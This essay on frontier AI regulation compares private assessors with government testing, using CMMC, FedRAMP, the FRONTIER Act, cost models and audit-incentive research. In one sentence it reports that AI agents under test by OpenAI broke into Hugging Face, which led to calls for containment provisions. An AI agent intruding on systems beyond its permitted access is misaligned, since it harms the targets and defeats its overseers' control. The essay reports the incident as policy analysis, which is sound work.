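Under CMMC, a certified contractor that significantly alters its network has to hire a C3PAO for another complete assessment, even if its certificate has two years left. The Cyber AB complains that this discourages contractors from improving their security. It wants assessors to be able to check only what has changed and to monitor systems between full assessments. AI developers change their products far more often, so requiring a full assessment each time would be unworkable, but if changes were ignored, the certificate would cover a system that no longer exists. Monitoring avoids both problems,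 but it replaces hundreds of small jobs for assessors with six large ones.

Six developers could therefore produce more assessments in a year than FedRAMP's 124 authorisations in fiscal 2025 up to late August, but the two markets would still differ. If auditing a whole company takes as much work as checking eight releases, 6 audits and 48 release checks employ the same number of people. Either way, the work comes from six customers, whereas FedRAMP's comes from hundreds of products.

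Stein and colleagues reach a similar view from their nine industries. They think public bodies may need to do more of the auditing if risks stay high and developers stay few, and that governments will need help from private auditors if the volume of audits is high. CMMC's three levels follow the same pattern. Stein and colleagues' evidence shows who governments tend to choose as auditors in each industry, but they didn't study whether the auditing works.

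### A break-even model

A simple model helps show what determines how many assessments would justify a market of private assessors. All its figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

If the government does *n* assessments itself, it pays F + *cn*. F is the fixed cost of permanent staff, secure laboratories and computing equipment, and *c* is the extra cost of each assessment. A private market costs A + *k*P + *dn*. A is the cost of public supervision, *k* is the number of private assessors, P is the fixed cost of each assessor, and *d* is the extra cost of each private assessment. Both formulas leave out the developer's cost of meeting the requirements, which is the same in both cases.

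The market is cheaper when A + *k*P + *dn* is less than F + *cn*. If *c* is greater than *d*, this happens when

*n* > (A + *k*P − F) / (*c* − *d*)

A market of private assessors breaks even when the number of assessments equals its extra fixed cost divided by the amount it saves on each assessment. If private assessors save nothing per assessment, no number of assessments can recover that fixed cost.

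Suppose F is 20, *c* is 1, and supervision costs 6. Suppose also that three private assessors each have fixed costs of 10 and spend 0.6 per assessment. The threshold is then (6 + 30 − 20) / 0.4, or 40 assessments a year. If 48 releases a year each get one assessment, the market is slightly cheaper.

But $6 million a year may pay only for staff who check credentials and read reports. FedRAMP's review of Microsoft's government cloud showed that supervisors also need enough expertise to notice what is missing from those reports. For frontier models, the people with that expertise are mostly the same ones the government would need to run the tests itself. If keeping them on staff raises A from $6 million to $18 million, the threshold rises from 40 to 70 assessments.

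| Assessments a year | Government does them | Market, light supervision | Market, government keeps its own experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26 | 39.6 | 51.6 |
| 48 | 68 | 64.8 | 76.8 |
| 96 | 116 | 93.6 | 105.6 |

At 48 assessments, the need for expert supervision is enough to make the government cheaper. In the extreme case, the government needs its whole testing unit just to supervise, so A equals F and the two cancel out. Savings on each assessment must then cover all of the private assessors' fixed costs, which takes 75 assessments a year with these figures.

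The government's $68 million in the middle row is plausible. Stein and colleagues think a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people for auditing, and 200 people at $300,000 each would cost $60 million.

Each additional private assessor adds 10 to the fixed costs and so raises the threshold by 25 assessments. With only one assessor and light supervision, the private option in this example is cheaper than the government at any volume, because the invented firm has half the government's fixed costs and no competitors duplicating them. A government that wants competition has to accept that someone will pay for several specialist teams to do work that one team could do.

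The saving per assessment is the figure most likely to differ between CMMC and frontier AI. PreVeil complains that C3PAOs bill by the hour for checks that are largely the same from one company to the next. That repetition also keeps the work cheap, and tests of new AI models involve much less of it. If the saving falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold doubles, to 80 with light supervision and 140 with expert supervision.

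The model so far leaves out mistakes, which for frontier AI could cost more than everything else in it. Suppose private assessors miss one more serious problem in every 2,000 assessments than government assessors do, and each missed problem costs $1 billion. The expected extra loss is $500,000 per assessment, which is more than the $400,000 saved, so no number of assessments would justify the market. If government assessors miss more by the same margin, the $500,000 adds to the savings and lowers the original threshold from 40 to about 18. A difference of one in 2,000 is too small to measure from a few dozen assessments a year, so a government would have to judge from indirect evidence, such as each assessor's incentives, skills and access.

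The model also counts all costs, whoever pays them. A finance ministry that looked only at its own budget would compare F + *cn* with A alone, and would nearly always prefer private assessors. This budget saving is a poor reason to choose them, because the government can charge developers for assessments it does itself. Stein and colleagues recommend paying for both public and private auditors through a mix of public money and industry fees.

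### Three assessors and six clients

If three private assessors share six developers equally, each has two clients. An assessor that loses one client loses half its work.

With the invented figures above, each assessor handles 16 releases a year at a total cost of $19.6 million. If it charges $1.3 million per release, it earns $20.8 million, a profit of $1.2 million. If one client then leaves, income falls to $10.4 million but costs fall only to $14.8 million, because the laboratory and most of the staff remain. The assessor would lose $4.4 million a year, and that prospect gives its managers a reason to soften a critical report.

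A typical C3PAO, by contrast, would lose about 6 per cent of its CMMC work if one client left, since there are 18 certificates per firm. It can fail a contractor and withstand the loss, and it may find another client the same month.

More competition would not help the AI assessors, because with six assessors for six developers, each would have a single client and could lose all its business at once. With fewer assessors, each would depend less on any one client, but developers would have less choice, and conflict-of-interest rules would reduce it further. If Larkfield had paid one of the three assessors for advice in the past two years, a rule like FedRAMP's would leave it with two. If one of those two then closed, its clients would have to move to the remaining firms, which might not have the capacity to take them.

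A thin market can also hurt developers. The newsletter Amuse on X warns that they could wait months for one of a few qualified assessors, and that a rich company can keep an assessor on retainer while a small laboratory runs out of money. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO examine the assessor market every year for capacity, independence and barriers to entry. The newsletter calls this useful but late, since GAO would report on a concentrated market only after it had formed. It recommends that Congress require waiting times to be published and decide whether developers may take valid evidence from one assessor to another, which would spare them from repeating a year's work when they switch.

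Portable evidence would make it easier for developers to leave a slow or incompetent assessor. The newsletter says that the possibility of exit "keeps an assessor honest". With two clients per assessor, I expect it would sometimes have the opposite effect, because a developer could also leave an honest assessor more easily.

### Surges and other clients

Supporters of private assessors can reply that these firms also do other work. A firm can move staff from that work when several developers want to release models in the same month, and earn money from other AI clients in months with fewer releases.

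CMMC gives some support to the point about surges. Certified assessors increased from 633 to more than 1,100 in about eight months, a rate of growth few government agencies could match. Certificates rose from roughly 1,100 in April, according to PJR's *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update*, to about 2,000 in August.

However, those assessors were joining a programme that had been recruiting since 2020, and many people already work in network security. A surge in AI releases would last weeks and a background investigation takes months, so only people who already had clearance and the right skills could help. Someone would have to pay them in the quiet months. Private firms would include that cost in their fees. A government could also pay it directly, by keeping private testers on contract for busy periods and having its own staff judge the results.

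Some assessment firms have many clients outside frontier AI. Schellman's *CMMC RFI Response* (2026) advertises that the company assesses against more than 90 frameworks, so it would survive the loss of any one of them. Suppose such a firm gets a fifth of its income from two frontier AI clients of equal size. If one leaves, the firm loses 10 per cent of its income, whereas a firm with only those two clients would lose 50 per cent. But the frontier team still loses half its work, and the firm may close it.

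It also matters whether the same people can do the other work. Penetration testers who check how well Larkfield protects its weights could spend the rest of the year testing banks and cloud companies. Specialists who test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen have fewer other potential clients, since a bank that wants its customer service chatbot checked does not need them. Diversification therefore works better for security audits than for tests of dangerous capabilities. It can also create new conflicts of interest if the other clients include Larkfield's investors, suppliers or rivals.

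Many C3PAOs seem to have little work besides CMMC assessments. About 80 per cent of them are small businesses, and The Cyber AB warned in August that CMMC's private assessors and trainers could not survive another long interruption without assurances from the department. The Cyber AB was lobbying at the time, so its warning may be exaggerated.

The suspension also shows how quickly a government can remove the demand it created. In September the department told contracting officers to take private assessment requirements out of contracts. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, whose vice-president is a certified CMMC assessor. In the survey, 21.9 per cent of contractors had delayed certification or significantly slowed their efforts, while 78.2 per cent were continuing or already had a certificate. Part of the remaining demand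 came from large contractors, which can require their suppliers to get certified whatever the department does. Only 23.3 per cent of these large contractors said they were relaxing their requirements.

Frontier developers have no large contractor above them to demand assessments, although major customers or insurers might come to do so. Without that demand, a private assessor would have to plan for a new administration cancelling the rule. Suppose it costs $20 million to set up an assessor. A firm that expects the rule to last ten years can recover $2 million a year, but one that expects it to last only four has to recover $5 million. With three assessors, the shorter period raises the model's threshold from 40 assessments a year to about 63, while six developers with eight releases each would provide only 48.

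A government could reassure the assessors by guaranteeing each a minimum income. It would then be paying for specialist teams even when they had no work, much as it would with its own testing unit.

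## How long does each model take to set up?

A government must approve private assessors before it can use them, or hire testers before it can test models itself. The table shows how long five regimes took to get from a political decision to a first completed assessment. One is the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, under which notified bodies, mostly private organisations, certify many devices before sale.

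| Regime | Political decision | Main step on the way | First completed assessment | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP (private assessors) | December 2011: White House memorandum | May 2012: approval of the first 3PAOs | December 2012: first authorisation | About 12 months |
| CMMC (mostly private assessors) | Mid-2019: announcement | December 2024: main rule takes effect | Early 2025: first certificates | About 5½ years |
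| EU Medical Device Regulation (mostly private notified bodies) | April 2017: adoption | January 2019: first notified body qualifies | Second half of 2019: first certificate | About 2½ years |
| UK taskforce, later UK AISI (government) | April 2023: announcement, with £100 million | November 2023: launch of the institute | May 2024: first published results | About 13 months |
| US institute, later CAISI (government) | November 2023: announcement | August 2024: access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | November 2024: first published results | About 12½ months |

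FedRAMP, which uses private assessors, took about as long to set up as the two government institutes. Its figure is a little too low because it counts from the memorandum, and officials had published draft requirements a year earlier, in 2010. But the institutes had an easier task, because they had no legal power to demand access and tested models with the developers' cooperation. Their first results also covered only a few capabilities, whereas FedRAMP's first authorisation covered a complete list of security controls.

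### Where the time went

FedRAMP began with controls that NIST had already written. The White House could bind federal agencies by memorandum, so nobody had to make a rule for private companies. FedRAMP also didn't have to wait for an accreditor, because GSA approved the first 3PAOs itself, with NIST's help, and began handing accreditation to A2LA only in 2013.

CMMC could also have started from a NIST list, but in January 2020 the defence department published a longer standard with five levels. A new accreditation body, now The Cyber AB, had to arrange training and examinations, and it authorised its first assessment firm in mid-2021. That November the department cut the levels to three, went back to NIST's requirements and put the scheme on hold until it had made new rules. It proposed the main rule in December 2023 and finalised it in October 2024. A second rule, which put CMMC into contracts,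 took effect in November 2025, more than six years after the department announced the scheme.

The private assessors were not the main cause of that delay. From 2022, private firms and department staff jointly assessed contractors who volunteered, so some assessors were working more than two years before the main rule took effect.

The European case is more worrying for anyone who plans to rely on existing firms. Notified bodies had certified medical devices for decades, but the new Regulation made them all qualify again under stricter requirements. A national authority examined each applicant, a joint team from the European Commission and other member states inspected it, and the applicant then had to correct any faults. The first notified body qualified 20 months after the Regulation entered into force.

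The shortage continued long after that. By October 2022, according to the Commission, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications from manufacturers and issued 1,990 certificates. Manufacturers were partly to blame, because many applied late or sent incomplete files. The EU had already moved the law's main start date from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2023 it gave the makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, because hospitals might otherwise have lost products they depended on.

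The British taskforce spent its first months hiring. It had money from the start and got a chairman in June 2023, and it could recruit researchers before anyone had agreed on a standard. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised it early access to their models that same month, but regular testing took longer to begin. In November 2024, UK AISI published its first results from testing a named model before release, jointly with the American institute. If setup counts as complete only when such results are published, the British effort took 19 months.

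Getting access to models took up most of the American institute's first year. It signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic almost ten months after it was announced, then published its first results less than three months later.

### What both models need, and what only one needs

Any assessor needs a method that gives usable results, people who can apply it, a secure place to work, and access to the model. If the work involves classified information, the testers need clearances whether they work for an agency or a firm.

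Compulsory assessment also needs a law, and usually detailed rules, whoever does it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November 2026 that would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review powerful models before release. The Commerce Department would first have to write regulations, as it would if private assessors did the reviews.

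Only the private model needs a procedure for approving assessors. Someone has to write the approval rules, decide what counts as a conflict of interest, examine the applicants and sometimes accredit the accreditor. The developer and the approved assessor must then agree on a contract. Most of these steps must happen in order, because a firm can't apply under rules that don't exist, and it has little reason to build a secure laboratory before it knows whether it will qualify.

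Government-conducted assessment needs a public budget, and the agency has to recruit staff on government salaries. It can do much of this while other officials are still writing the rules, and can meanwhile test willing developers' systems, as the British and American institutes did. This gives government assessment an advantage in speed, but a smaller one than it seems, because a government that relies on private assessors also needs experts to supervise them.

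### The FRONTIER Act's clock

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require private firms that assess the largest developers to be licensed as independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO would judge whether a developer's frontier AI framework and other precautions reduce catastrophic risk enough.

Passing the FRONTIER Act has already taken longer than its supporters hoped. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee to amend and vote on it in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

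The Democrats then won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, a Republican. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January has to start again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the timing of any AI law uncertain.

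If the July text became law on 1 July 2027, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to publish draft licensing rules, consider public comments and issue the final rules. It would act through a new Under Secretary for AI Security. The bill sets no deadline for deciding an application. Once the Under Secretary had licensed the first IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", the largest developers would have a year to retain one. An IVO would have to report at least every six months.

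The table shows three possible timetables. The first two allow three months to grant a licence, and the third allows six. The third also allows 16 months for the rules, with six for drafting and ten to get from proposal to final version, which is how long that step took for CMMC's main rule.

| Step | Everyone hurries | Developer and IVO use all the time allowed | The rules are late as well |
|---|---|---|---|
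| Licensing rules | December 2027 | December 2027 | November 2028 |
| First licence | March 2028 | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| Developer retains an IVO | April 2028 | March 2029 | May 2030 |
| First report to the government | July 2028 | September 2029 | November 2030 |
| Time since enactment | 12 months | 27 months | 40 months |

July 2028 is the earliest realistic date, and it requires a developer to hire an assessor nearly a year before it has to, which it might do for the sake of its reputation. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. That could speed things up, but only a licensed IVO could carry out the assessment.

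Three months may be optimistic for granting the first licence. An applicant has to submit a plan covering its tests, its staff and subcontractors, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

A new office would do this work. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* shows that an earlier draft of the legislation gave the job to CAISI. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, that draft also gave CAISI $100 million a year, partly to build and oversee the IVO programme. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act provides no money for licensing.

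A simpler check could come sooner. Within a year of enactment, developers above a lower threshold of revenue and spending would have to hire an auditor with relevant expertise, but the auditor would not need a licence. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The first audits would have little to examine, though, because the framework is due on the same day the auditor must be hired.

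### If no IVO qualifies, or only one does

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has no fallback if the Under Secretary never licenses an IVO with capacity. The year would never begin, and the largest developers would never have to retain an IVO. Nobody outside the company would then have to assess whether its precautions were adequate. Developers would still have to report incidents and get the simpler audit, and the Commerce Secretary could still suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

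The states might not be able to fill the gap, because the July text stops them from imposing new audit duties on AI developers, even while the federal scheme isn't working. Illinois could be affected most because, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), its frontier AI law requires third-party audits, while those in California and New York do not. Trahan's revision would help by letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), although she has not yet released the full text.

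Licensing a single small IVO would start the one-year deadline for every developer, even if that IVO had room for only one client. With six developers, five could reach the deadline with no IVO to hire, and each could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General could decide not to sue them, but the bill doesn't provide for an extension.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists yearly GAO reports on the assessor market, which would give Congress some warning of a shortage. The first is due within a year of enactment, so in the example it would appear by July 2028, a few months after the first licence. In the slowest timetable, it would appear before the licensing rules.

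The EU set a fixed date for its medical device rules and had to extend it when there were too few notified bodies. The FRONTIER Act ties its deadline to the first licence, which makes an early shortage less likely but sets no limit on the delay. Congress could avoid both problems by adding a date after which CAISI would assess any developer that couldn't find an IVO. CAISI would then have to keep enough staff to do this, even if private firms eventually took all the work.

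### How much AI changes in the meantime

A developer making eight major releases a year, as assumed earlier, would release eight models before the first IVO report on the fastest timetable, 18 on the middle one and about 27 on the slowest. Some of those models might get voluntary government tests, but nobody would have to assess them under the IVO scheme.

The FRONTIER Act began to look out of date within weeks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month after the bill's introduction, Kelley reported that Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models because of the incident. By November, according to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was adding audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

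An IVO's methods could become outdated just as quickly. In the middle timetable, a firm might write its testing plan in January 2028 and deliver its first report 20 months later. The Under Secretary must revoke the firm's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete, or if the firm departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work. A cautious firm would therefore ask for approval before making big changes. Government tests also go out of date, but the testers can rewrite them without asking anyone to renew a licence.

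On the slowest timetable, the first IVO report would take more than three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI" when complaining about a proposal to restrict state AI laws for that long (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Could private evaluators start at once?

Government testing looks faster to start for a handful of developers, because CAISI and UK AISI already have staff and working relationships with developers. A June 2026 executive order told agencies to develop a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

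Compulsory government testing could also begin sooner than IVO assessments. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Suppose this bill also became law on 1 July 2027 and the Commerce Department finished its rules by late December. If a developer had a major release every six or seven weeks, the NSA would finish its first review between late January and mid-April 2028. That is three to six months earlier than the fastest IVO timetable and at least 17 months earlier than the middle one.

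This depends on the NSA having enough skilled people on the first day. If it didn't finish a review in time, the bill would let the developer release the model anyway, so a slow start would leave some models without a completed review.

Supporters of private assessment can reply that the comparison is unfair because it includes the time needed to license private firms but assumes the government's testers are ready. Private evaluators such as METR are also already working. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that the industry's specialists have greater capacity than the government. An agency could appoint some private evaluators by contract next month and let them start with any developer that agreed.

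Much of this reply is right. Most of the delay in the IVO timetables comes from rulemaking, licensing and the year developers have to choose a firm, and direct appointment would avoid nearly all of that delay. The simpler audit in the FRONTIER Act shows that the bill's sponsors were willing to use private auditors without licensing them first. For voluntary work that involves no secrets, there is little reason to expect an agency to start sooner than an experienced private evaluator.

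The reply is weaker for tests that involve classified information. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. He is arguing for his own bill, but the months that CMMC assessors wait for background investigations support his point about clearances. His view of capacity conflicts with the Foundation's, perhaps because the Foundation is discussing whether a company's framework is adequate, while Gottheimer wants tests of whether a model could help build a weapon.

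Private evaluators could start on unclassified work while they waited for clearances. For example, they could attack a model's safeguards or check whether staff follow the release procedure, while government scientists ran the weapons tests. The government could then require the evaluators to get a licence within, say, two years, much as FedRAMP approved its first assessors itself and arranged outside accreditation later. But officials would have to choose the first firms before they had rules for judging whether those firms were independent.

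## Does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?

A competent assessor can still have a reason to write a lenient report. Suppose Larkfield hires a firm called Wexcombe to attack the safeguards on its new model, and the safeguards fail more often than Larkfield has claimed. Wexcombe can say so plainly or describe the failures as minor. Larkfield will need an assessor for its next model, and is more likely to choose Wexcombe again if the report is lenient. Other developers may also hear that Wexcombe is easy to work with.

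If the truth comes out, though, Wexcombe may lose clients who need a report that others will believe. It may also have to pay damages to people the model harmed, or lose its licence.

Some invented figures show how these forces compare. In the earlier example with three assessors and six developers, losing one of its two clients costs an assessor $5.6 million a year. If Larkfield might otherwise stay for three more years, Wexcombe could lose $16.8 million. If a soft report raises the chance of keeping Larkfield from 70 to 95 per cent, it is worth a quarter of that, or $4.2 million. If exposure would cost Wexcombe $20 million, the soft report pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 21 per cent.

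For frontier AI, that chance could be low. Weak safeguards may do no visible harm for years because nobody dangerous happens to attack them. If a disaster does follow, the damages may be far more than Wexcombe owns. A firm with only $20 million to lose has no more reason to fear a $2 billion claim than a $20 million one.

The problem doesn't depend on dishonest assessors. If several honest firms use different methods, developers can simply hire the ones whose methods find less.

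### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the company under audit no longer chooses or pays the auditor. Many polluting plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm since 1996. The four economists and the state's pollution regulator changed the terms of these audits for some plants and not others.

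The existing system had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

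The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 under reformed rules and left the other 240 under the ordinary ones.

| | Ordinary rules | Reformed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
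| Repeat measurements | Almost none | A random 20 per cent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the repeats |

Engineering colleges took the repeat measurements without warning, usually ten days after the auditor's visit and at the same places in the plant. The colleges could not compete for these audits, so they had no business to win from the plants. Near the end of the second year, they also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants audited under the ordinary rules.

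The ordinary audits were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the air pollution limit for suspended particles, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Auditors put 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, but the colleges found only 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

Under the reformed rules, false reports fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules reported more pollution where the reformed rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors. Auditors still reported too many plants as just under the limit for particles.

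Plants under the reformed rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within legal limits barely changed. A few extremely high readings at comparison plants enlarge the estimate, and capping them lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants had good reason to respond because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants.

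The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the plants received them as a package. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy payments, which began a year after the other changes, did contribute. Auditors' pollution readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the payments started, although something else could have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues also think the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat measurements.

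For frontier AI, the most useful finding is that Gujarat's private auditors became much more accurate without becoming public employees. But the reform needed an outside body to assign the work, money to pay for it, a second team that could repeat the measurements, and a regulator willing to punish offenders. Repeating a pollution reading is much easier than repeating a judgement about whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The researchers also had plenty of audit firms to choose from, with 42 in the first year and 34 in the second.

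### Other auditors and their clients

Factory audits show a similar pattern. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited the supplier before, had less training or experience, or was all male.

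Nobody assigned these auditors at random, so other differences could explain some of the pattern. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might be better run, for example. The finding about returning auditors still matters for AI, because familiarity could make an assessor more lenient even if the company being assessed doesn't pay the fee. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to look where they looked last time and to adopt the managers' point of view.

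Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies that rated those investments. Many top-rated investments later lost much of their value. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. They also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

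Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a client that paid it millions in consulting fees. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audit and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can fine auditors.

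But public companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had asked for mandatory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. A body like the PCAOB, which Brundage and colleagues want for frontier AI, makes leniency riskier for the auditor, who still has a reason to please the client.

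Even an honest assessor can also miss a fraud if its client decides when it visits and what it sees. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that PIP paid, had certified PIP's quality system for years. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence, and French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was negligent. Because companies can hide evidence before a scheduled audit, the EU now requires notified bodies to make some visits unannounced.

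### Pressure on government assessors

Government assessors don't depend on the company they assess for their next contract, but industry and politicians can still influence them in other ways.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased offshore oil fields and collected billions of dollars a year from the companies that drilled there. It also inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 people. A month later, the department's inspector general reported that inspectors at one Louisiana office had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from oil companies. One had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company. Much of this happened years before the explosion, and the findings don't show that gifts caused the accident. The government then broke up MMS, partly to separate safety inspection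 from collecting revenue.

Companies can influence assessors without giving them gifts such as hunting trips. Short and colleagues cite research in which government inspectors who had continuing relationships with a company gave it the benefit of the doubt and imposed milder penalties. An agency can also come to depend on industry's expertise, as many critics said American aviation regulators did by delegating certification work to Boeing. AI testers may also be swayed by the prospect of a much better-paid job with the developers they test.

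Political pressure on AI testers is already a concern in the United States. The administration removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that his successor, Chris Fall, joined in April 2026 and left after about three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports the loss of three testing chiefs in about a year.

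There was a reasonable argument for removing Burns, since a director who used to work for one developer has a potential conflict of interest when testing that company and its rivals. But the administration was in an open dispute with Anthropic at the time, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These requests don't prove that anyone changed a result, but people outside government have little chance of noticing such a change if the centre publishes nothing.

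The government is also one of the developers' customers. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. They then fell out because Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology in Pentagon work.

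The courts have disagreed about this. Over the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, in a separate case about a different rule, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority said that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s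 Case Next?*).

The September ruling matters for assessment because the majority relied partly on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude. A safety tester would normally count restrictions on harmful uses in a developer's favour, but the Pentagon treated some of them as a danger. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, not help with pathogens, so it need not affect a biological weapons test. Still, any federal test of Claude now comes from an administration that is fighting Anthropic in court.

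Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its findings unless they are secret. It could also fund the centre through fees on developers, so that its budget depended less on yearly political decisions. MeriTalk reports that Obernolte wants a law making CAISI a permanent unit of NIST, which would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself protect its director. Each of these protections would also make the centre harder to correct when it makes mistakes, because politicians couldn't influence it as easily.

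### The case for competing private verifiers

Some people would rather have private firms compete to do the testing. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues for this in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She begins with a government order in June that made Anthropic cut off access to its Fable 5 model on national security grounds. (Straight Arrow News says the order covered only foreign access.) Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that rival models could do the same and that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. Hadfield thinks there was no neutral way to settle who was right.

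Hadfield calls her proposal "regulatory markets". The government sets the level of safety developers must meet and licenses private organisations to check that developers meet it. Developers must buy this oversight but can choose which licensed organisation provides it. The organisations compete to develop better checks, and the government can revoke the licence of any that does poor work. The policy writer Dean Ball supports a version he calls "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit that works with Hadfield, has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

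Supporters think legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Hadfield would not simply give CAISI more money to run the tests, because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and someone first has to develop the science. A few small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce now do much of the best independent work, with whatever access they can negotiate. She expects compulsory verification to attract investment and talent to the field.

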